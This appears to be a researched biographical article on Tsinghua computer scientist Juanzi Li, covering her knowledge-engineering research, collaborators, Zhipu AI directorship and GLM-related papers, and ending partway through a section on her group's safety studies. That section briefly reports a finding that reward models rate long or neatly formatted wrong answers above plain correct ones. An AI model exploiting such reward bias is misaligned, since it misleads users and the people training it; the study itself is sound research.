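# Juanzi Li: career, research and role in Zhipu AI

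## Who is Juanzi Li, and what posts has she held?

Juanzi Li (李涓子) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She joined the department in 2001 and has long led its Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which works on turning text and web data into knowledge that computers can search and reason with. She is also a co-founder and non-executive director of Zhipu AI, the company that grew out of the group and develops the GLM language models.

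### Knowledge engineering, ontologies and knowledge graphs

Knowledge engineering is the branch of artificial intelligence that records what people know in a form a program can use. Traditionally, a specialist in some field, such as a physician, explained its facts and rules to engineers, who encoded them by hand. Harbin Engineering University's *Research Areas* contrasts this with what it calls big data knowledge engineering, in which most of the material comes from what ordinary users write online, in huge quantities and many formats, and the knowledge base has to improve and extend itself. Most of Li's work, on news, social networks and Wikipedia, belongs to this newer kind.

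An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A small ontology for academic life might contain four kinds (person, university, laboratory, city) and a few rules, for example that only a person can "work at" a university. It contains no facts about any particular person or university. Those facts go into a knowledge graph, a database that stores them as entities and the named relations between them. Each fact has three parts:

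| Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| Juanzi Li | works at | Tsinghua University |
| Jie Tang | works at | Tsinghua University |
| Knowledge Engineering Group | belongs to | Tsinghua University |
| Tsinghua University | lies in | Beijing |

Drawing each entity as a dot and each relation as an arrow produces a graph in the mathematical sense. No row links Li to Beijing, but a program can answer the question "Which researchers work in Beijing?" by following the arrow from Li to Tsinghua and then the one from Tsinghua to Beijing. The ontology also helps the program catch errors. If someone enters that Beijing works at Tsinghua, the program can reject the row, because Beijing is a city and only persons work at universities.

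Two such databases can be hard to combine. One may use the relation "works at" where the other uses "employer", and a program must work out that they mean the same thing. Researchers call this task ontology matching, which was one of Li's main topics in her first decade at Tsinghua.

### Education and university posts

According to *Juanzi LI*, her profile on her department's website at Tsinghua University, Li earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology from Shanxi University in 1986 and a master's degree in the same subject there in 1989. She received her doctorate from Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology in 2000. She then did postdoctoral research in Tsinghua's Department of Electronic Engineering until 2001, when she joined the computer science department.

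The entry does not cover the eleven years between Li's master's degree and her doctorate. Doctoral study would normally take only part of that time, so she may well have held a job first, but the entry lists no employer before Tsinghua.

The entry does not name her doctoral supervisor either. Tech Buzz China's *LI Juanzi (李娟子)* (2026), a profile from a research outlet that covers Chinese technology companies, names Huang Changning. This is plausible, since Huang worked on Chinese language processing at Tsinghua in the 1990s. But Huang's role remains unconfirmed, because the profile gets a character in Li's name wrong (娟 for 涓) and its account of her laboratory's history is doubtful.

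The date of her professorship is similarly uncertain. *Juan Zi Li*, a page on the investor website Zonebourse, lists her as a professor at Tsinghua from 2002, only a year after she joined the department. Investor databases often record an academic career as a single job title, so the 2002 date may mark the start of her employment at a more junior rank. It is weak evidence for when she became a full professor.

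Her earliest dated administrative post was deputy director of the department's Institute of Software and Theory, from 2004. Ontolog Forum's *Juanzi Li*, an undated entry from an online community of people who build ontologies, lists her under a similar title, deputy chair of the Institute of Software, and as "Principal" of the Knowledge Engineering Group.

It is unclear whether Li still holds the institute post. The Tsinghua entry dates it "2004-", with no end year, but much of the entry's text is old. In that text, Li says she has published about 90 papers, and the newest research grants listed began in 2011. Someone later added an award from 2017 and papers up to 2019. A bibliographic database lists at least 359 papers by her, under *Juan-Zi Li*, between 1999 and 2024. Open-ended dates in the Tsinghua entry are therefore good evidence of when she took up a post, but they don't reliably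 show that she still holds it.

Newer evidence supports her professorship and shows that she was still an active member of her laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2026. Bin Xu, a professor in the same laboratory, lists her as a current colleague on his staff page. His selected publications include two papers with her on using language models in teaching, both from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language processing. The association's archive also lists a 2025 paper under her name on training small language models with the help of larger ones.

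Li holds a post at Zhipu alongside her university career. Simply Wall St's investor page, *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited* (Zhipu's listed name), lists her as co-founder and non-executive director, with a tenure dating from the company's founding in 2019.

*Juanzi Li*, a profile on the scholar-ranking site Academic Influence, lists a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua and a master's and doctorate from Stanford. All three contradict the Tsinghua entry. A university department is far better placed to know where its professor studied, so its entry is the one to trust.

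### The Knowledge Engineering Group

KEG (知识工程研究室) is a research laboratory in the computer science department. According to its own description on OpenI, a Chinese open-source AI platform, the group was founded in 1996 and studies the theory, methods and applications of knowledge engineering in a networked environment. It lists its main subjects as social network analysis, news mining, the semantic web (an effort to publish web data with meanings that machines can read) and knowledge graph construction.

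The group reports grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's 863 high-technology programme, a European Union framework project and a British Newton fellowship, along with work for Xinhua News Agency, Tencent and Huawei. According to Li's own list of projects, IBM funded four joint projects between 2006 and 2011, and the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Centre of China's environment ministry paid for a data format for exchanging records from a radiation database.

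Tech Buzz China credits Li with founding the laboratory in 2001, but the group dates its own founding to 1996, four years before Li completed her doctorate. The group's date is more reliable because its members know its history first-hand, while Tech Buzz China is a third party whose profile contains other mistakes. Li joined the department in 2001, and the profile may have confused her arrival with the laboratory's founding. If the 1996 date is right, she joined an existing group and later became its head. Ontolog Forum's entry lists her as head but gives no start date.

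Jie Tang, the other central figure in the group, is a specialist in data mining and social networks. Tsinghua University has described him as professor and associate chair of the department, and as leader of AMiner, a system that collects and analyses data on researchers and their papers. (Tech Buzz China lists Tang among Li's former students, a claim that needs better support than that profile can give it.)

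Li and Tang's joint leadership seems to have been a practical division of work more than a matter of matching titles. The group's publication list at Tsinghua University shows that each ran a line of research with its own students and co-authors. Of the sixteen papers listed for 2020, Tang is an author of fourteen and Li of three, and they share only one, on a dataset about online courses. Li's papers from these years are mostly about knowledge graphs and extracting facts and events from text, while Tang's are mostly about networks and recommendation systems.

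The separation used to be less sharp. Six papers listed under 2017 name both Li and Tang, on subjects that include online courses, readers' comments on news and influence in social networks. The two have also supervised doctoral students together. The list is visibly incomplete, so it can't be used to judge who produced more. For 2021 it has seven papers, all by Li and none by Tang, although Tang was publishing heavily in that period.

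The group has since grown beyond its two senior figures. Xu's page lists Li, Tang, Yuxiao Dong and Lei Hou as professors there, which makes five including Xu.

### Roles in learned societies and research centres

Li's earliest roles outside the department were with the Asian Semantic Web Conference, a regional meeting for research on machine-readable web data. Her later roles are with the China Computer Federation, the general professional body for computer scientists in China, and the Chinese Information Processing Society, which specialises in the computer processing of Chinese and other languages. The federation also has a committee on Chinese information processing, which is separate from the society.

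The main source for her more recent posts is *Juanzi Li*, an undated speaker biography on Underline, a platform that hosts recordings of conference talks. It was probably written in late 2021 or later, because it mentions a national prize that the Chinese government presented on 3 November 2021.

| Body | Role | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Semantic Web Conference | Local organisation chair | 2006 | Tsinghua University |
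| Asian Semantic Web Conference | Member of the steering committee | 2007–2009 | Tsinghua University |
| China Computer Federation | Deputy director, Chinese Information Processing Technology Committee | From 2010, no end date | Tsinghua University |
| Chinese Information Processing Society | Director, Language and Knowledge Computing Committee | No dates; probably in post in late 2021 or after | Underline |
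| Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University | Director, Knowledge Intelligence Research Center | No dates; probably in post in late 2021 or after | Underline |

The Knowledge Intelligence Research Center belongs to the university's AI institute, while KEG belongs to the computer science department. The centre was active by 2021, when it and Zhipu, founded two years earlier, jointly issued *2020年人工智能几个重点领域顶级国际学术会议分析报告*, an analysis of the previous year's leading AI conferences. The report counts papers, authors, countries and institutions using data from AMiner, the laboratory's software.

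### Honours

Li's first listed award is a second-class Wang Xuan Award for achievements in news technology, in 2009. Her team won it for work on the Chinese News Markup Language, a 2006 national standard for labelling the parts of a news item so that different computer systems can exchange it. Li was the standard's fourth author and led the project to build software for managing material in that format. Xinhua then used the software in its editing systems for text, images and multimedia.

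Underline also lists a first prize from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2013. The group's description on OpenI partly supports this. It mentions a first prize from the same association, but as an award to the laboratory and without a year.

Sources conflict over Li's 2017 Beijing Science and Technology Progress Award. Her Tsinghua entry lists it as second class, while Underline lists it as first prize. The university would normally be the more reliable source, but its entry misspells Tsinghua in her email address and has an extra digit in her fax number. Xu lists a first prize in the same award for 2017 among his own honours. He does not name the project, so he and Li could have won separate prizes, but as members of the same laboratory they more likely shared one. Li's award was therefore probably a first prize, and Beijing's official list of 2017 winners would settle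 the question.

Her most senior honour is the second prize of the 2020 State Science and Technology Progress Award, which the government presented in Beijing in 2021. It went to a project on mining scientific and technical information and delivering it as a large-scale knowledge service. The department's announcement, Tsinghua University's *计算机系唐杰教授团队获得国家科学技术进步奖二等奖*, names Tang as the project's leader but does not list the rest of the team, so the evidence for Li's share in the prize is the Underline biography. Xu lists the same prize among his awards, which is consistent with a team drawn largely from KEG.

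## What did she work on before large language models, and with whom?

Before large language models, Li worked mainly on collecting facts from scattered sources and putting them into a form that programs could combine. Her work from this period included RiMOM, a program that matches ontologies; ArnetMiner, a search engine for researchers; a national standard for labelling Chinese news; and KEPLER, a language model trained partly on a knowledge graph. She was first author of the main RiMOM paper, but other people led ArnetMiner and KEPLER.

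### RiMOM and ontology matching

Ontologies need matching because different people build them, often in different organisations or languages, and may choose different names for the same thing or use the same word for different things. In *RiMOM* (2009), Li, Tang and colleagues illustrated the scale of the problem by entering "publication" into an ontology search engine, which returned more than 2,774 results.

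Researchers already had many ways of comparing ontologies, and most systems combined several of them using fixed weights. Li and her co-authors argued that a fixed combination can do worse than a single method. If an English and a French ontology have the same layout, for example, comparing their names only adds noise. RiMOM therefore measures how alike two ontologies are before it decides how to match them. It uses two measures, each between 0 and 1:

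- **Label similarity** is the number of identical names, divided by the number of concepts and properties in the larger ontology.
- **Structure similarity** looks only at entries that have narrower entries below them. Two such entries count as alike if they have the same number of narrower entries and sit at the same depth. RiMOM divides the number of alike pairs by the larger ontology's total of such entries.

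Suppose two libraries each describe their holdings with six terms:

| Library A | Library B |
|---|---|
| Publication | Publication |
| Book (a kind of publication) | Book (a kind of publication) |
| Article (a kind of publication) | Paper (a kind of publication) |
| Person | Person |
| title (property) | title (property) |
| author (property) | writer (property) |

Four of the six names match, so label similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. In both libraries, "Publication" is the only entry with narrower entries below it, and it has two, so structure similarity is 1.

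RiMOM then gives each possible pair of terms two scores. One compares the spelling of their names, and the other compares the words attached to them, such as descriptions and examples, giving rare words more weight. "Article" and "Paper" might score 0.1 on spelling but 0.9 on descriptions. An S-shaped curve adjusts these scores to 0.12 and 0.88. RiMOM weights each score by the corresponding similarity measure, divided by the larger of the two measures. Spelling gets a weight of 0.67 and descriptions get 1, so the combined score is (0.67 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88) / 1.67, or about 0.58. Equal weights would give 0.50.

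Next, RiMOM raises the score of any pair whose neighbours also match. "Publication" and "Book" have obvious matches, which makes it more likely that "Article" and "Paper" match too. When structure similarity is 0.25 or less, RiMOM ignores the hierarchy in this step and uses only the links between concepts and their properties.

If Library B used Chinese names throughout, label similarity would be 0, so RiMOM would ignore spelling and rely on layout, including each term's depth and number of properties. It could identify "Publication" this way. But "Book" and "Article" sit in equivalent positions, so RiMOM could not tell them apart by layout alone unless their properties differed.

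The team entered RiMOM in the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, a contest for systems that match ontologies. On its benchmark of bibliographic ontologies, RiMOM came first of nine entrants in 2006 and third of thirteen in 2007. In 2007, 95% of the matches it proposed were correct (its precision), and it found 87% of the correct matches (its recall).

Using neighbours raised recall by ten percentage points. Choosing the strategy for each task, which was the paper's main new idea, added only about two and a half points to both precision and recall. The gain was larger for ontologies that differed in both names and layout, but the team had tuned RiMOM's thresholds on cases from that group, so the larger gain is probably somewhat overstated.

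RiMOM did less well on more realistic material. On website directories in 2007, it reached 44% precision and 71% recall. Two agricultural vocabularies, with about 16,000 and 41,000 terms, were so large that the team switched off the structural methods, and matching still took about eight hours. Li's entry at Tsinghua University lists a national grant for "Large-Scale Dynamic Ontology Matching" from 2010 to 2012, which suggests that she went on to work on the problem of scale.

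Jie Tang was first author of an earlier RiMOM paper, in which the researchers set the weights by hand. Li was first author of the 2009 paper, which made the choice automatic. The other authors were Yi Li of Tsinghua and Qiong Luo of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

### ArnetMiner

Researchers' names cause similar trouble, since many researchers share the same name. This problem had to be solved to build ArnetMiner, later renamed AMiner, a search engine for researchers and their papers. *ArnetMiner*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, described the system at a data mining conference in 2008.

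To build a profile, ArnetMiner searches the web for a researcher's name and uses a trained classifier to pick out their homepage. It splits the page into small units, such as words, dates and images, and labels each one, for instance as a job title, a university or an email address. It chooses all the labels on a page together because one label often helps determine the next. For example, a year beside the word "PhD" is probably the date of a doctorate.

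The team tested this on 898 hand-labelled pages. ArnetMiner's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.4%, compared with 73.6% for a method that classified each item separately.

ArnetMiner collects papers from online databases and uses links between them to work out which papers under the same author name were written by the same person. A shared co-author is strong evidence that one person wrote both papers, a citation from one to the other is weaker, and publication at the same venue is weaker still. The program assigns each paper to the person whose other papers it most resembles, updates its description of each person, and repeats until no paper is reassigned.

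In a test on fourteen names, this method had an average F1 score of 91.4%, against 80.6% for a simpler way of grouping papers. Results varied widely by name. For "Lei Wang", a name shared by 40 people with 109 papers between them, the score rose from 51.4% to 88.9%. For "Yi Li", shared by 21 people, it fell from 90.7% to 82.1%.

The test was easier than real use because the researchers told the program how many people shared each name. Tang and his co-authors acknowledged that nobody could supply that number by hand for every author.

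ArnetMiner finds experts with a statistical model that treats each author as a mixture of topics, each with its own likely words and publication venues. A search for "semantic web" can therefore find someone who writes about ontologies but rarely uses that phrase. Topics alone were too broad to give good results, so the team combined them with ordinary word matching.

Seven computer scientists judged the results. On a measure of ranking quality, the combined method scored 89.6% for finding authors, compared with 73.4% for word matching alone. The improvement for finding papers was smaller, from 46.4% to 51.0%.

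*Extraction and Mining of an Academic Social Network*, by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, reported 448,470 researcher profiles and 981,599 publications after about two years of operation. Tang's Tsinghua University page later gave the size as over 136 million researchers and 200 million papers. The researcher figure is far larger than the world's research workforce, so it probably includes duplicate records and many people who wrote only one or two papers.

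In 2020, SIGKDD, the data mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave the 2008 paper its first Test of Time Award for Applied Science, according to the organisers' press release carried by Synced (2020). Tsinghua University's *Prof. Jie Tang and his Team from Tsinghua CS win ACM SIGKDD* has the same year. Other sources differ, but an earlier date is impossible because, according to the Tsinghua article, SIGKDD began giving a separate award for applied work in 2020.

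Tang led ArnetMiner, and Li contributed to it. Tang was the paper's first author. Li was fourth of six authors, two of whom worked at IBM's research laboratory in China. In her Tsinghua entry, Li links her work on the system to its method of searching for experts.

### The Chinese News Markup Language

RiMOM and ArnetMiner deal with inconsistent records after people have created them. The Chinese News Markup Language, GB/T 20092-2006, is a shared standard meant to prevent such inconsistency in news. It uses XML, a format in which named labels mark where each piece of information begins and ends, so a program can find a story's headline, author or date without guessing from the layout.

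The standards group at Xinhua's technology bureau wrote in 2006 that the standard was meant to let people share and use Chinese news worldwide. Li's Tsinghua entry lists her as the standard's fourth author and dates her software project for Xinhua to 2007–2008, with an update in 2010–2011.

People outside Xinhua used the standard too. In *State news standard research and application system design*, Yin and Cao (2012) compared the standard with other news formats, argued that its structure had advantages, and designed a system for publishing news with it. China revised the standard in 2013 and again later. Li is not among the main drafters of the later revision.

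### KEPLER and the move to language models

By the late 2010s, researchers were training neural networks on large amounts of text and then adapting them to different tasks. These language models handled grammar and meaning well but were less reliable on facts, since a given fact might appear only a few times in the text. Knowledge graphs stored millions of facts, but the usual methods for learning from them didn't use text written about each entity.

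In *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained one model on both text and a knowledge graph. They started from RoBERTa, an existing language model, and trained it to restore hidden words in ordinary text. They also trained it on facts from the graph, such as (Tsinghua University, lies in, Beijing).

For the graph task, the model reads a description of Tsinghua University and turns it into a list of numbers, *h*. It does the same with a description of Beijing to get *t*. The relation "lies in" has its own list, *r*. Training adjusts the numbers so that *h* + *r* comes close to *t*. The remaining distance is

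$$d = \lVert h + r - t \rVert$$

which is the sum of the differences between the two lists, ignoring minus signs. The model also sees a false fact, such as "Tsinghua University – lies in – Paris", with distance *d′*. The penalty for the graph task is

$$L_{KE} = -\log \sigma(\gamma - d) - \log \sigma(d' - \gamma)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is a cut-off that the researchers choose. The penalty is small when the true fact's distance is well below the cut-off and the false fact's distance is well above it. The joint training objective simply adds the penalty for wrongly restored words:

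$$L = L_{KE} + L_{MLM}$$

Both tasks train the same network, so what the model learns from the graph can also affect how it processes text. The team built the Wikidata5M dataset for this purpose. It contains about 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million facts, and pairs each entity with the opening section of its Wikipedia page.

| Test | KEPLER | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relation between two entities in a sentence (F1) | 72.0% | 70.2%, RoBERTa with the same extra text |
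| Identifying what kind of thing an entity is (F1) | 76.2% | 74.3%, RoBERTa with the same extra text |
| Completing facts about new entities (correct answer in top ten) | 71.9% | 54.6%, an earlier method that reads descriptions |
| Completing facts about known entities (correct answer in top ten) | 24.4% | 39.2%, a standard graph method |

The last two rows cannot be compared with each other, because the test on known entities has millions of possible answers and the test on new entities has only a few thousand.

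KEPLER's clearest advantage was with new entities. A standard graph method cannot represent an entity that was missing from its training data, while KEPLER can do so from a description. The standard method did better on known entities. Wang and his co-authors attributed this to KEPLER's size, which limited them to training it with one false fact per true fact and 30 passes through the data, compared with 64 false facts per true fact and 1,000 passes for the standard method.

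Joint training was necessary, because the score for identifying relations fell to 62.0% with the graph task alone. But the gains on language tasks were only about two points, and KEPLER did not recall facts reliably. On one set of fill-in-the-blank questions, it answered 24.6% correctly, slightly more than the comparable RoBERTa model (23.2%) but less than BERT, an older language model (31.1%).

The field had changed since RiMOM, which compared words by counting them, using rules and thresholds that its designers chose. KEPLER uses a language model to process text and trains it on the knowledge graph.

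By 2025 Li's research centred on language models. All thirteen of her papers from that year in the Association for Computational Linguistics archive study or use them. One, *SeaKR*, takes nearly the opposite approach to KEPLER. It leaves facts in an outside source and looks them up when signals inside the model indicate uncertainty.

It is hard to tell what Li contributed to KEPLER. She was the sixth of seven authors, and the paper lists Zhiyuan Liu and Jian Tang as corresponding authors. (Jian Tang worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and is not Jie Tang.) The team published the code under the Knowledge Engineering Group's name. A bibliographic database lists the paper as a 2019 preprint and a 2021 journal article.

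### Her main collaborators

| Person | Position at the time of the joint work | Latest known position | Tie to Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jie Tang | At Tsinghua by 2008; professor and associate chair by 2020 | Professor in KEG | Colleague and co-author |
| Lei Hou | Co-author by 2017; post at that time unclear | Professor in KEG | Colleague and co-author |
| Xiaozhi Wang | In Tsinghua's computer science department, probably as a student | Unclear; co-author in 2025 | Co-author |
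| Zhiyuan Liu | In the computer science department and the Knowledge Intelligence Research Center | Unclear; co-author in 2025 | Colleague and co-author |

Jie Tang, who is also a founder of Zhipu AI, was Li's main collaborator in the 2000s. They still publish together, though less often. Tang co-wrote two of the thirteen papers from 2025, including *LongBench v2*, which tests how well language models understand very long documents. Hou and Wang also worked on that paper.

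Lei Hou has become her most frequent co-author, co-writing twelve of those thirteen papers. Their earlier work includes a 2017 method, developed with Tang, for matching readers' comments to the news topics they discuss. They also worked with Liu in 2018 on linking names in a text to the right entries in a knowledge base.

Xiaozhi Wang was the first author of KEPLER, which lists him with the kind of email address that Tsinghua issues to students. He wrote four of the 2025 papers with Li and Hou, including *LinguaLens*, a study of which parts of a language model handle grammar and meaning. Neither KEPLER nor these later papers identify Wang's or Hou's doctoral supervisor, so calling either of them Li's student would be a guess.

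Zhiyuan Liu and Li belonged to the same university research centre when they worked on KEPLER, but Bin Xu's list of the laboratory's professors does not include Liu. In 2025 Liu, Li and Hou published *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents*, which describes a system in which language models play the teacher and classmates of a human student. The team tried the system with students in two real courses.

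## What is her part in Zhipu AI and the GLM models?

Li is a non-executive director of Zhipu AI, so she helps oversee the company but does not manage it. She holds just under 1% of its shares. She is not an author of the papers that introduced the GLM models, though her name appears on later reports about them. Her group has used GLM models in its experiments and built a well-known test of how language models handle long texts.

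### From laboratory to listed company

Zhipu grew out of KEG in June 2019. According to TechNode (2025), the company began working on large language models in 2020. Caixin (2026) reports that it committed to these models after OpenAI launched GPT-3 in May of that year.

Zhipu first took part in Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training on that scale was so slow and expensive that Zhipu switched to smaller GLM models. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters and bought second-hand graphics chips from game developers to save money. It unveiled GLM-130B in August 2022.

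Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 each in its Hong Kong offering, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion (US$6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Trading began on 8 January 2026, and by 22 June the company's market value had reached HK$1 trillion, about nineteen times its value at the offer price.

### Her seat on the board

On 19 December 2025, shortly before the listing, Knowledge Atlas Technology named "Dr. Li Juanzi" as one of its three non-executive directors. The executive directors were Liu Debing (also chairman), Zhang Peng (chief executive) and Zhang Xiaohan. Three independent directors were due to join them. Li was still listed in the same post on the board list that Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) published on 7 July 2026.

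A non-executive director votes on the board's decisions and supervises the managers but, unlike an executive director, has no management job. Hong Kong companies must also appoint independent directors, who have no close ties to the business. Li is not an independent director, and she belongs to the group of shareholders that controls the company.

Sources disagree about when she joined the board. Zonebourse dates her directorship to 2019. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Management* gives her, as of May 2026, 6.9 years in the company's leadership but less than a year on its board. If Simply Wall St is right, she became a director between May and December 2025.

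The later date is more likely. Simply Wall St lists several other directors as having served 1.2 years, which suggests that it tracks individual appointments, while the 2019 date just matches the company's founding. Li may still have sat on an earlier board, before the company prepared to list.

### Her shareholding

Li owns about 3.37 million unlisted shares. They make up 0.76% of the whole company and 1.5% of its unlisted shares, which are about half the total. Zonebourse also shows 1.52%, apparently because it divided her unlisted holding by the number of listed shares.

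ET Net's *Super Quote* (2026) lists a much larger figure, 123 million shares, beside her name. This is the joint holding of a group of shareholders who have agreed to act together. The site lists the same total for Tang, Liu, Zhang Peng and Xu Bin, who is probably her laboratory colleague. Tang's own stake, 26.8 million shares according to ET Net's *Company Information*, is about eight times Li's.

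### Did she co-found the company?

Simply Wall St calls Li a co-founder, and Zonebourse calls her the founder. Finterra (2026), a market commentary, credits Li and Tang with the spin-off from KEG. But Caixin's account of the founding team has only three people, all of whom met at KEG:

| Founder | Background | Main responsibility at Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Jie Tang | Doctorate from Tsinghua in 2006; built AMiner | Technology, as chief scientist |
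| Zhang Peng | Joined KEG in 2005 after a master's degree | Commercial business, as chief executive |
| Liu Debing | Joined Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013 | Raising and managing capital, as chairman |

The company's board lists give Li's title as non-executive director. They do not label anyone a founder, including Zhang and Liu, so they do not settle whether Li is one.

Whether Li counts as a founder of Zhipu depends on how the word is used. In the narrow sense, founders start a business and build it up. The three founders Caixin names fit that description, but Li kept her university post, and there is no good evidence that she ever managed Zhipu. In a looser sense, founders include people whose earlier work or support made the company possible. Li fits this sense well because she helped lead the laboratory that Zhipu came from.

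Li belongs to the controlling group, which formally ties her to all three people Caixin names as founders. This supports calling her a co-founder in the looser sense but does not prove that she was one, because Xu also belongs to the group and Simply Wall St does not list him as a co-founder. It is reasonable to call Li a co-founder as long as this does not imply that she ran the company.

### Her name on the GLM papers

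GLM stands for General Language Model, a method Du, Qian and colleagues introduced in *GLM* (2021). They removed stretches of text from a passage and trained a model to write them back, one piece at a time. To fill the gap in "Tsinghua University lies in ____, the capital of China", the model can use the words on both sides. Tang was the paper's last author, and Li was not an author.

*GLM-130B* (2022), by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, describes a model of English and Chinese with 130 billion parameters. The paper's authors include Tang and Zhang Peng, but Li is also missing from this list. Both papers have fewer than twenty authors, and a major contributor would normally be among them, so Li was probably not a central figure in creating GLM.

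Her name appears on *ChatGLM*, the 2024 report on the models up to GLM-4. That report lists more than fifty authors alphabetically by given name, so her position doesn't indicate what she contributed. The 2025 report on GLM-4.5 lists well over a hundred authors, with Li third from the end in a group of Tsinghua professors that also includes Tang, Xu and Dong. Senior researchers usually come last on computer science papers, which suggests that she advised or supervised people on the project.

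Her name on such a long list shows that the team counted her as a contributor, but not what she did. She might have helped design the model, supervised students who did, or commented on the work.

Xin Lv and Yushi Bai, who have both written several papers with Li, also co-wrote the GLM-4.5 report, where Lv is listed second. Researchers who worked with Li therefore helped build GLM directly, whatever her own role was.

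### Pre-training distillation

*Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2025), which Li wrote with Peng, Lv, Bai and three others, uses a GLM model to train a smaller model. In this technique, called distillation, the small "student" model learns from the larger "teacher". Developers usually do this late in training, by having the student imitate the teacher's written answers. Li and her colleagues applied it during pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Li was the last of the seven authors.

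Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The chef added a pinch of salt", and two students try to predict the last word:

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| pepper | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| sugar | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| anything else | 0% | 30% | 10% |

Ordinary training looks only at the probability of the word that actually came next. Both students gave "salt" 50%, so both get the same penalty, 0.69. But Student B has a better idea of what else might fit. Distillation rewards this by comparing the student's whole set of probabilities, *q*, with the teacher's, *p*:

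$$L_{KD} = -\sum_{w} p(w)\,\log q(w)$$

The sum runs over every possible next word *w*. Student A's penalty is 1.34 and Student B's is 1.05. The student can therefore learn from the teacher about words that do not appear in the text at all. Training combines the two penalties:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{LM} + \alpha\,L_{KD}$$

Here *L*<sub>LM</sub> is the ordinary penalty, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets.

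In the first experiment, the teacher was GLM-4-9B, with 9 billion parameters, and the student had 1.9 billion. The researchers used 100 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The teacher has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so saving all its predictions would take around 60 petabytes, far more than most laboratories can store. The researchers kept only the most likely tokens at each point, stopping at 95% of the probability or 100 tokens, whichever came first. This cut the storage about 4,000-fold.

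The student did 1.6% better on average, across a set of standard tests, than a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. The team then varied four parts of the design:

| Design choice | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Processing the predictions | How many of the teacher's predictions to keep, and how far to even out their probabilities |
| Penalty | The formula for comparing student and teacher, and the weight α |
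| Scale | The sizes of the student and teacher, and the amount of text |
| Timing | Whether the predictions come from a finished teacher or from one still in training |

Larger students generally gained more from distillation, but a larger teacher did not always give better results. One likely reason is that a very small student cannot reproduce the finer distinctions a much larger teacher makes. A developer with several possible teachers should therefore test them instead of choosing the biggest.

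The 1.6% gain is modest, and it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. Training the student would then take about 1.1 × 10²¹ calculations, and running the teacher over the same text would take about 1.8 × 10²¹. With the combined total, the team could have trained the student alone on about two and a half times as much text, which might have improved it more.

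Distillation is more economical when the teacher's predictions require little extra compute. A developer can save these predictions once and reuse them for several student models, or collect them while training the teacher. Zhipu releases models in several sizes, so the method could suit it, but the experiment does not show that the company trains its commercial models this way.

### LongBench

Li's group has also worked on measuring what language models can do with long texts. This matters for GLM because developers compete on how much text a model can take in at once. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Caixin reports that it can take in 1 million tokens, up from 200,000 for the previous version. A model that accepts a document that long may still fail to find and combine the right information in it.

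Bai, Lv and colleagues, with Li again as last author, built *LongBench* (2023) to test this in English and Chinese. The benchmark combines 21 datasets, with tasks such as answering questions about one or more documents, summarising reports and completing computer code. In many of the tasks, answers are scored by how many words they share with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can lose marks.

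The group's newer version, LongBench v2, avoids this problem by using 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would get 25% right. The texts range from about 8,000 to 2 million words. When the group published it in December 2024, the best model that answered directly got 50.1% right, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, got 57.7%.

Human experts scored 53.7%, but they had only fifteen minutes per question, too little time to read most of the texts in full. The result therefore does not show that o1-preview understood long documents better than an expert who had read them properly.

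## What has her group found about AI safety, and what has she said about AI risk?

Li is the last of six authors on each of two AI safety studies. One found that a small share of a language model's internal units accounts for most of the effect of its safety training. The other found that reward models, which score answers during training, often rate a long or neatly formatted wrong answer above a plainer correct one. Li's own views on AI risk are harder to establish.

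### How the group looked for safety neurons

A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron is a small unit that computes a single number, its activation, and then adds its own fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number. If the list is *r*, and neuron *j* has activation *a<sub>j</sub>* and pattern *v<sub>j</sub>*, the neurons in a layer change the list to

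$$r' = r + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

A neuron with an activation near zero therefore has almost no effect. Llama 2 7B, one of the models the group studied, has about 350,000 neurons.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but it is hard to see what this training changes inside the model. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible. They first posted the paper in June 2024 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Xiaozhi Wang and Lei Hou, two of Li's regular collaborators, are co-authors.

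The team trained four models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 3B) to follow instructions, then gave a copy of each further training on pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less harmful one. Their training method turned activations up or down and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each neuron kept the same pattern, so the team could compare it directly before and after safety training.

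To find candidates, they ran both versions on the same text and measured how much each neuron's activation differed:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

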